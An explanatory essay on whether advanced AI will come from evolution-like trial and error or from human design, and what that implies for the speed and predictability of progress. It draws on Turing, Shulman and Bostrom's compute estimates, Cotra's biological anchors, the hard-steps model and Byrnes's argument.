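# Would advanced AI develop by evolutionary trial and error, and what would that mean for the speed and predictability of progress?

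## What it means to evolve or to design an intelligent machine

People can try to build an intelligent machine by design, choosing each change because they understand why it should work. They can also use selection, which means trying many variants, keeping the ones that score best, and building the next variants from those. Researchers disagree about which route artificial intelligence (AI) takes, and their answers affect how fast they expect AI to improve and how far ahead they think anyone can forecast its progress. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed combining the two in 1950, in one of the field's founding papers.

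Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether a digital computer could converse in writing so well that a questioner would often mistake it for a person. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough and thought the main obstacle was writing the program. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. As a quicker method, he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped a child's mind would contain little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets".

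Turing did not expect anyone to get this "child machine" right at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. He likened this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, a change to that structure corresponds to a mutation, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

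Turing gave two reasons to hope that this process would be faster than evolution. He called survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages", and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge a machine sooner. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, since someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Neither advantage requires fully understanding the machine. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil, and he deliberately allowed for machines whose builders had used a largely experimental method and so could not explain how the machines worked.

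### Variation, selection and retention

Biologists often use three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems will evolve, Boudry and Friederich stress how little these conditions require. They don't limit where the variants come from or who does the selecting, so breeding only the gentlest dogs meets all three.

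The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea beyond biology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he held that every gain in knowledge, from a bacterium's search for food to a scientific theory, comes from "blind variation and selective retention". Variation means producing candidates that differ. Selection means favouring some according to how they perform. Retention, the easiest of the three to overlook, means carrying the favoured ones into the next round.

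Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, shows how much retention contributes, using an example that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each carrying the letters A to Z, and opens on a single phrase. Spinning every wheel at random once a second takes about 10<sup>25</sup> years on average to open it. Spinning the wheels one at a time, and leaving each alone once it shows the right letter, takes about ten minutes. By Arthur's formula, spinning all the unsolved wheels together cuts this to a minute and a half. The spins are equally random in every case, but the quick searches get a signal for each correct wheel and keep that wheel in place. Arthur also points out that this works with a single lock, without reproduction or a population. If correct wheels slip back too often, though, gains disappear as fast as they arrive and the search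 becomes effectively random again.

### Three scales between evolved and designed

Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024) argue in *Engineering is evolution* that evolution and design lie on one spectrum. Their example from bioengineering is a promoter, a short piece of DNA that controls how strongly a cell reads a gene and has around 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences. At one end of the spectrum, an engineer with no knowledge tries sequences at random; at the other, an imaginary "oracle" who knows everything about the cell writes down the perfect sequence at the first attempt. Real methods fall in between. An engineer may start from a promoter that works poorly, screen hundreds or thousands of altered copies and breed from the best, or may use a mathematical model to propose a handful of candidates and test those. The engineer who uses a model still varies and selects; knowledge only reduces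 the number of trials (variants made and scored), and with it the time and computation needed.

How much knowledge the job requires depends on how good the result must be. Castle and colleagues report that about one in ten random 100-letter DNA sequences shows some promoter activity. Blind trial and error is therefore enough to find a weak promoter, though it has almost no chance of finding the best one.

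Castle and colleagues classify each method by how many variants it tests at once and how many rounds it runs. Three scales behind those numbers are the most useful for comparing AI with evolution.

**How informed each change is.** Variation is blind when changes arise without regard to whether they are likely to help, as genetic mutations do, and guided when whatever proposes the changes has information about what is likely to help. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models part of this difference mathematically, using a population whose environment has changed. If selection acts only on fixed, inherited behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when few individuals start with the right behaviour, because selection can only spread what already exists. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the time no longer depends on how many started with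 the right behaviour. Individuals that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster still, but each additional variant helps less. In the most favourable case, the gain in the rate of adaptation grows roughly as 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 adds only about as much as going from 1 to 100.

Turing's experimenter, who traces a weakness to its cause, gets much more information from one failure than evolution does. An animal's death does not show which of thousands of genes was at fault. Evolution is like trying combinations on a lock that either opens or stays shut, where a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. A lock that clicked at each correct wheel would reveal much more.

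Trials can take very different amounts of time. Castle and colleagues note that an experiment on fast-growing bacteria can run for hundreds or even thousands of generations. A human generation takes two or three decades. Trials would also be slow in Turing's scheme, because he assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. His experimenter would make well-chosen changes and learn a lot from each, but would wait a long time between them.

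How informed a search is and how long each trial takes can vary independently. A blind search whose trials take a millisecond may be faster than an informed search whose trials take a year, so we learn very little about a process's speed from calling it "evolutionary".

### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. An algorithm, usually gradient descent, sets these values rather than a person. Gradient descent adjusts all of a model's parameters together in the direction that most reduces its error.

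Suppose a network has to sort photographs into cats and dogs. The engineers define a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the correct labels. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure many times. Each step replaces *s* with *s* − *η*∇*L*, where *s* is the parameters, *L* the loss, ∇*L* its gradient and *η* the step size. The program normally estimates the gradient from a random sample of the training data, so engineers call this method stochastic gradient descent.

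One can also train the same network by a method much closer to mutation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a family of methods that make many randomly altered copies of the parameters, score each copy, and shift the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. These methods need only the scores, so they work even where the score changes abruptly and calculus does not apply. They are not sharply distinct from gradient descent. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) notes that evolution strategies approximate it, and *Direct From Darwin* (2026) attributes the habit of linking evolution to gradient-free methods to a tradition in computing, with no basis in the mathematics of evolution. Arthur even counts gradient descent as a case of cumulative selection, though he concedes that the gradient biases the changes, which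 he compares to selective breeding.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no list of correct answers. The model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Turing described the principle in 1950, writing that a reward signal should make the events that led to it more probable and a punishment signal should make them less so. He had used it to teach a simple "child machine" a few things, though he did not consider the experiment a success. He also warned that rewards alone carry little information.

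Both methods involve a search process and the thing it finds, which *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) calls the outer algorithm and the inner algorithm. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the learning procedure is the outer algorithm and the trained player is the inner algorithm. Similarly, evolution is the outer algorithm that found the human brain.

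### Four levels of trial and error

Training is only one of the places where AI development involves trial and error, and much confusion comes from running them together.

At the lowest level a training program adjusts a model's parameters, as with the cats and dogs.

At a higher level, a search can run over whole programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of several such systems that Lo and Zhao cite, AI agents modify their own code, test the modified versions, and keep the successful changes for later generations. The variation is therefore guided to the extent that the agents understand the code.

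Researchers also select among ideas, and Lo and Zhao's most striking example comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The agents tried different formulations of the problem, shared partial findings and built on the promising ones. They reached the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a computer could check. AI researchers, human or artificial, search among ideas for new models in much the same way. An agent that picks its next approach because another's partial result looks promising is hardly varying blindly. Campbell would have called this variation blind, and Christophe Heintz criticises that part of his account of science while defending the wider project.

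Finally, finished products compete. Boudry and Friederich observe that a market meets Lewontin's conditions: products differ, most descend from earlier products, and buyers' choices determine which lines thrive and which die out. But people decide what to build and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations and competing in the wild. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes such "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects.

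An answer at one level may not hold at another. A company may train a network with gradient descent, which uses precise information at every step, even though someone more or less guessed the network's layout. The levels are also nested. To test one idea for a better training method, researchers may have to train an entire model, so a single trial includes a whole search over parameters. To test a product, a company has to release it and wait for customers to respond. Trials therefore tend to take longer and cost more at higher levels, so the speed of the search over parameters is poor evidence of how fast search is at the other levels.

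### Speed and predictability

In discussions of AI progress, "takeoff" is the period leading up to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. A takeoff is continuous if transformative AI arrives in line with what earlier trends suggested, and discontinuous if it arrives far above them. By one common test, a takeoff is continuous if world economic output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A continuous takeoff could still be very fast, since output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, compared with four in this test.

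Speed and predictability are also separate questions in Arthur's lock. The searcher who solves 23 wheels in order spins at random, yet the result is both quick and easy to forecast. The lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel, and about two attempts in three finish within two minutes of the ten-minute average. A lock with only five wheels that gives no sign until all five are right takes four and a half months on average at one spin a second, and the average is a poor guide. About one attempt in twenty succeeds within the first week, while one in fourteen is still going after a year. Progress resembles the first lock when it adds up from many small gains and the second when it waits on one breakthrough.

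## The view that intelligence has to be evolved and will therefore come slowly

One argument for expecting slow progress is that machine intelligence has to be developed by trial and error. On this view, the advances that matter are discoveries nobody can plan, and most attempts at them fail. A more intelligent searcher would still have to make those attempts.

### Luck and failure

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay circulating on an internet forum by November 2011, argues against expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design, uses the added intelligence to improve it again, and soon leaves humans far behind. The essay compares intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", things nobody suspected existed. A brighter light reaches further, but each gain in intelligence may also leave the next discovery further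 away and harder to reach. An explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than those distances, and the essayist sees no good reason to assume it does.

The essayist grants intelligence several advantages over evolution. An intelligent searcher can pursue a goal, think ahead, skip intermediate forms that would do worse, run experiments to answer a particular question, and copy what others have found. But the essayist argues that nobody can aim at something they don't know exists, so intelligence and evolution "both rely on dumb luck" to find anything truly new. In this view, even Einstein was lucky to be working after earlier discoveries had made his own possible.

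The essayist uses two examples to argue that intelligence is only modestly better than evolution. Evolution produced altruism, which the essayist considers more ingenious than anything people have designed at that level, and aircraft still can't match the manoeuvrability or energy efficiency of birds and insects. The flight example is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out beneath the essay that small bodies are stronger for their weight because of how materials scale, so an eagle's lifting power is poor evidence of better design. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to refine flight, while the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. Both examples show that evolution found solutions people have not equalled, but they don't show how fast evolution and intelligence each search for solutions.

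The essayist also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. Chess suits this kind of learning because a program can play itself millions of times and each game ends with a clear result. But AlphaZero does show that a search can depend on many failures and still be quick if each trial is short.

### Thinking without trials

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a reason why attempts might stay slow. The title is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. No one can work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things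 take days, months or years, however clever their designer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the cells they imitate, but researchers still have to check them against real cells.

Kelly accepts that such an AI would speed science up, but denies that the results would arrive at once. How far his argument applies depends on how much of the necessary evidence people already have. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and OpenAI's agents needed only days for their Navier–Stokes result. Predicting the shapes of proteins and doing AI research are intermediate cases. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes well from data that laboratories had spent decades collecting. AI experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for anything to grow, but they can still take a lot of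 time and computation.

The two arguments have different consequences for forecasting. If progress depends on luck, nobody can say when the next advance will come. Progress that depends on experiments of known length, such as five-year clinical trials, may be slow but still easy to predict.

### What a replay of evolution would cost

Neither essay quantifies the slow route. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) does, although it was examining an optimistic argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. One version of this argument relies on genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by altering candidates and breeding from the best. If computers could carry out as much selection as our ancestors underwent, they might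 produce similar results. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast those computers would have to be.

They start with nervous systems because they think the insights relevant to AI lie there and engineers can skip the evolution of cells and their chemistry. They count neurons rather than animals because an evolutionary search has to score each variant, and scoring a brain plausibly means simulating how it develops, learns and thinks. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, they would have 10<sup>24</sup> in total. This is a generous estimate, since many insects have far fewer. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

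The replay has to cover a billion years, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year of running time. It must therefore run a billion times faster than life did. Computer scientists measure speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second, and call a single operation a FLOP. If simulating one neuron in real time takes *c* FLOPS, the replay needs

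10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × *c* = 10<sup>34</sup> × *c* FLOPS.

The value of *c* depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 for a very simple model of a neuron and 1.2 million for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation than Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that represent whole groups of neurons at once need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple neuron model. The table shows the calculation, with the last column multiplying each speed by the 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year.

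| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOPS) | Total operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Many compartments, dearest case | 12 billion | 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

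Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. To reach 10<sup>31</sup>, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, but the least demanding model they describe takes about one. They don't explain the difference.

The gap matters little to their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that pace would make computers about 10<sup>15</sup> times faster, only just enough to reach the published low end. Reaching the corrected low end would take about 120 years, and reaching the high end would take nearly 190.

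Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total by a different method in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She used several "biological anchors", which are guesses at the computation needed to train such an AI, each based on a quantity in nature. Her evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes it in full. She multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS to get 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. For the second figure, she assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> animals are alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm to which she assigned 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS.

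The lowest estimate in the table is within a factor of about three of Cotra's total. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since one estimate counts mostly insects and the other counts worms. Both also leave out most of the detail inside a neuron, and more detailed models can add another ten orders of magnitude.

Training today's AI systems takes far less computation. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but warns that this figure rests on vague public statements. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure. Even Shulman and Bostrom's published low end, converted to FLOP, is 3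 × 10<sup>38</sup>, about 600 billion times the Grok 4 figure.

The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 200-trillion-fold gap would close in about twenty years. But developers have achieved that growth partly by spending much more each year, and they can't keep increasing their spending that quickly for two decades.

### Why the totals don't predict what engineers need

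These calculations estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. If one repeat would produce human-level intelligence, that amount is an upper limit on what is needed. A more efficient method would need less, but the calculations don't show how much less. Cotra gave her evolution anchor only a 10% weight. She also expected better algorithms to reduce its requirement to about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP by 2100, and on her projections even this anchor gave a roughly even chance of transformative AI this century.

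Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution wastes effort if the goal is intelligence:

- Evolution does not aim at intelligence. Much of its selection goes into other traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Intelligence has costs, including higher energy use and slower maturation, so selection often works against it. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning.
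- A population can get stuck at a dead end, a variant that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. An engineer could notice this and change the search, or set a smoother series of tests.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

Avoiding this waste should save a lot of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom say they don't know whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That range is so wide that it allows almost any answer about how much computation would be needed. Starting from 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a saving of 5 orders would leave a total billions of times larger than any known training run. A saving of 15 would reduce it to the size of today's largest runs, and with a saving of 25, a good home computer could finish within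 hours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's method in 2021. He saw little reason to expect the biological totals to match what AI would need, since a machine need not use computation as brains or evolution do. He also thought her dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in February 2026, finds that no such methods had appeared by then and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But her central forecast, in the 2050s, already looked too late, mainly because she had underestimated improvements in algorithms. She had expected these to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the gain was closer to 200%. Computing power was easier to forecast than the benefit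 of better methods, which Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate either.

Sempere objects that the sums also leave out the environment. Neurons respond to a world, so a replay of evolution has to simulate that world too, just as a program learning the board game Go needs a board. He roughly estimates that the video game Minecraft needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOPS. Cotra's figure for the average animal is 10<sup>4</sup>, so even a world that simple would take more computation than the brains in it unless about fifty million animals shared it. A planet with a realistic atmosphere would take enormously more. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to build on this criticism in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* in 2023 but made little progress.

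Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. Engineers could use abstract problems chosen to reward reasoning, and could test a candidate without simulating its whole life. That seems right for skills such as mathematics, but less obviously so for abilities that depend on dealing with a messy physical world. Nobody has a good estimate of how rich an environment must be for general intelligence to evolve.

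### Whether Earth was lucky

All these totals assume that evolution on one Earth is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it, with a case where only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces such brains. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own origins will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

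The difference affects how much computation is needed. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, an engineer who replays evolution faithfully should expect to need about a million attempts, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

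Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because you were certain to be there on heads and had a 1% chance on tails.

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, which makes them even.

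These rules lead to different conclusions about evolution. Under self-sampling, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that evolution succeeded, whether success is common or rare. Our own existence is therefore no evidence about which world we live in. Under self-indication, a world where intelligence evolves easily is favoured because it contains vastly more observers like us, which multiplies its odds by about 10<sup>1000</sup>. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, the easy world would still be overwhelmingly more likely.

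Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people are suspicious of drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. The same rule implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does. Someone who accepts that result can largely dismiss the worry that Earth was extraordinarily lucky, but everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

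Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligent observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, as did crows and elephants on other branches. Going from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain is therefore unlikely to require extraordinary luck.

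This evidence doesn't settle how likely the earliest and latest steps toward human-level intelligence were. The shared ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps other useful features, so an improbable event could have happened earlier. No other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence, which may be because the last steps are hard, or because the first species to complete them takes over the niche and stops others from following. Crows' brains may also work in ways that don't scale up to human-level thought.

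### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter noted in 1983 that intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the time the planet can support life. He saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to how long a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

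In the "hard steps" model, evolution has to pass several steps in order, each of which would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking locks by trial and error. Suppose everyone gets one hour to open five locks, which take between a hundredth of an hour and a hundred hours each on average, and you hear only about the people who open all five. In those rare successes, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would, in such a case, have opened in perhaps 15 or 20 minutes.

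The model limits how many hard steps there are likely to have been. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*, so of the planets that complete them within a habitable period *T*, a share of (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup> do so by time *t*. If Earth had 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left when humans appeared, *t*/*T* is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early. With a hundred, about one in five billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

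The model rules out a history in which luck sped up evolution at hundreds of points, so it limits how many extremely difficult steps there could have been. But it doesn't limit how difficult each step was, as the lock that takes a million years shows. A single sufficiently improbable step would make a faithful replay of evolution hopeless as a way to build AI, unless engineers could skip the step by supplying its result themselves.

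Mills, Macalady, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth's environment set the pace of evolution. Complex animals, for example, could not appear until the atmosphere held enough oxygen. An innovation may also look unique because the first lineage to evolve it kept others from doing so, or because other lineages that evolved it died out without leaving a trace. If they are right, the late arrival of humans is much weaker evidence that intelligence is improbable. The billions of years that evolution took would also be a poor guide to how long the search itself takes, because for part of that time the necessary conditions, which an engineer can provide from the start, did not yet exist.

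### More than random mutation

Evolution can only have found brains by keeping partial successes and building on them, as in Arthur's lock. The slow view also tends to portray evolution as luck accumulated over an enormous number of attempts, but there have been too few attempts for luck alone to be enough. Eric Baum, whose estimate Shulman and Bostrom cite, put the number of creatures that have ever lived at between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup>. A stretch of DNA only 67 letters long has more possible sequences than that.

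Mutation isn't evolution's only source of variety either. Sexual reproduction makes new combinations of genes that have already helped two parents survive, and bacteria can take up working DNA from other bacteria. Evolution also reuses old parts for new purposes. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, yet all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on control genes such as PAX6, which were already present in their common ancestor. The variation is still blind, because nothing picks a combination for being likely to help. But the parts have already worked in living organisms, so a new combination of them has a much better chance of working than a random string of DNA.

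Recombination and reuse make evolution more effective than the phrase "random mutation" suggests, and may reduce an engineer's advantage over it. They also weaken the argument from luck, because much of what looks like a new discovery is an old part in a new place. Neither has to be slow, since a computer can copy a working piece of code into another program in well under a second.

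## The view that engineers will design AI and outpace evolution

Evolution's record can also be grounds for optimism, because if a process with no understanding or foresight produced intelligence, people who have both should be able to do it sooner. Moravec argued this in 1976 by comparing intelligence with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly. Moravec thought that animal minds should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom). Turing had expected his experimenter to beat natural selection for similar reasons.

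### The argument and the premise that carries it

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using their ability to build such a machine, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

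Someone might object that evolution had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who objects this way must reject the first. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because it moves from what evolution did to what engineers can do.

Shulman and Bostrom split the argument from evolution to engineering into two claims. The first is that producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution, and whether that is true depends on how lucky Earth was. The second is that problems that were not extremely hard for evolution will not be extremely hard for engineers either. They point out that the history of life can't support this second claim, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Anyone with enough confidence in engineers would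 not need the argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind search cannot.

The comparison with flight has the same gap. People had watched birds for thousands of years before the first powered airplane flew in 1903. Birds were proof that flight was possible, but nobody could have used them to predict when a flying machine would arrive.

Chalmers also doesn't commit to one route to advanced AI. He lists brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron), artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only the last. His argument is compatible with engineers outpacing evolution by running a better selection process than nature's, so a further argument is needed to show that people will do the designing themselves.

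### Byrnes's three conditions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a particular interest in how the brain learns, supplied one in 2021. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the whole range of problems people can. Some people expect training to play the part of evolution and to produce a mind that nobody designed. Byrnes says this analogy holds only if AGI development meets three conditions:

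- People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. The programmers look at what it found and have no idea how it works or why it learns anything. It might, for example, plan by searching through possible future moves without anyone knowing.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and the outer algorithm can be switched off. A person who gets a hard question doesn't have to breed for a few generations before answering.

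Byrnes thinks any two of these conditions could hold together, but he doesn't expect all three. He considers it quite likely that people will design the learning algorithm and use automated search to adjust a few settings, such as the step size or the number of layers, which would rule out the second condition. He also considers it likely that the system will keep learning while it works, as people do, which would rule out the third.

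He prefers to compare the code that programmers write to the genome, training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained model to an adult's way of thinking. The table compares the two analogies.

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If code is like the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing and revising code |
| Genome | The model's trained parameters | The code |
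| Learning within a lifetime | Learning by the finished model while in use | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the model does with what it has learned in use | What the trained model does |

The choice between them greatly affects speed. In the middle column, each training run has to do work that took evolution hundreds of millions of years, while in the right-hand column it only has to do what a child does while growing up, because engineers have already done the rest.

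A reader suggested adding evolution to Byrnes's table, with competition between code libraries as its counterpart. Better code spreads through an industry over thousands of days because it wins customers, academic prestige or the attention of individual researchers. Byrnes answered similar suggestions by saying that people still do most of the design. But what he calls "the usual engineering approach" includes trial and error as well as theory. He is contrasting people with automated search, so his argument leaves room for a lot of selection by people.

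### Why he expects people to write the learning algorithm

Byrnes starts with past cases of engineers copying nature. Those who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding body plans over many generations. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and the first builders of walking robots borrowed from animals, in each case without an automated search. A commenter replied that machine learning is already an exception, because it relies on enormous automated searches and its trained models have improved greatly with little change to the algorithms that train them. Byrnes agreed that arguments from precedent "only go so far", though he thought the training algorithms had changed in important ways too.

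He also appealed to the history of AI, writing that people had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of.

His next argument explains why that might continue. Automated search is the best way to build a program that takes little computation to run and is "horrifically complicated". A program that labels photographs meets both conditions, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it has to capture more detail about what trucks and dogs look like than anyone could write down. Learning algorithms meet neither condition. Running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing many variants takes far too long. They also rest on a few general principles that people can discover and write down, such as the principle that things already seen are likely to turn up again.

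The time needed to run the learner becomes a severe problem if the goal is AGI. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to build up a common-sense understanding of the world from nothing. An outer algorithm that changed the learner and started again after each run would get very few results to work with. Rather than wait decades for it, programmers would inspect each result, work out what had gone wrong and run small tests.

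Byrnes also expects a program found by search to run slowly. If a neural network needs to sort a list and its builders did not foresee this, training may find a way to sort by multiplying large tables of numbers, since that is mainly what neural networks do. Ordinary sorting code would be far faster on the same chip. He thinks a whole AGI could be slower by many orders of magnitude. A commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers can choose a network that suits their hardware and let training use its efficient operations. The commenter expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about, though neither of them measured it.

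### Learning algorithms found by machine

The historical claim is the easiest to test, and a counterexample already existed when Byrnes made it. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to search for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions, and one that learned from the correct answers. The search built these programs from 65 high-school-level mathematical operations. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

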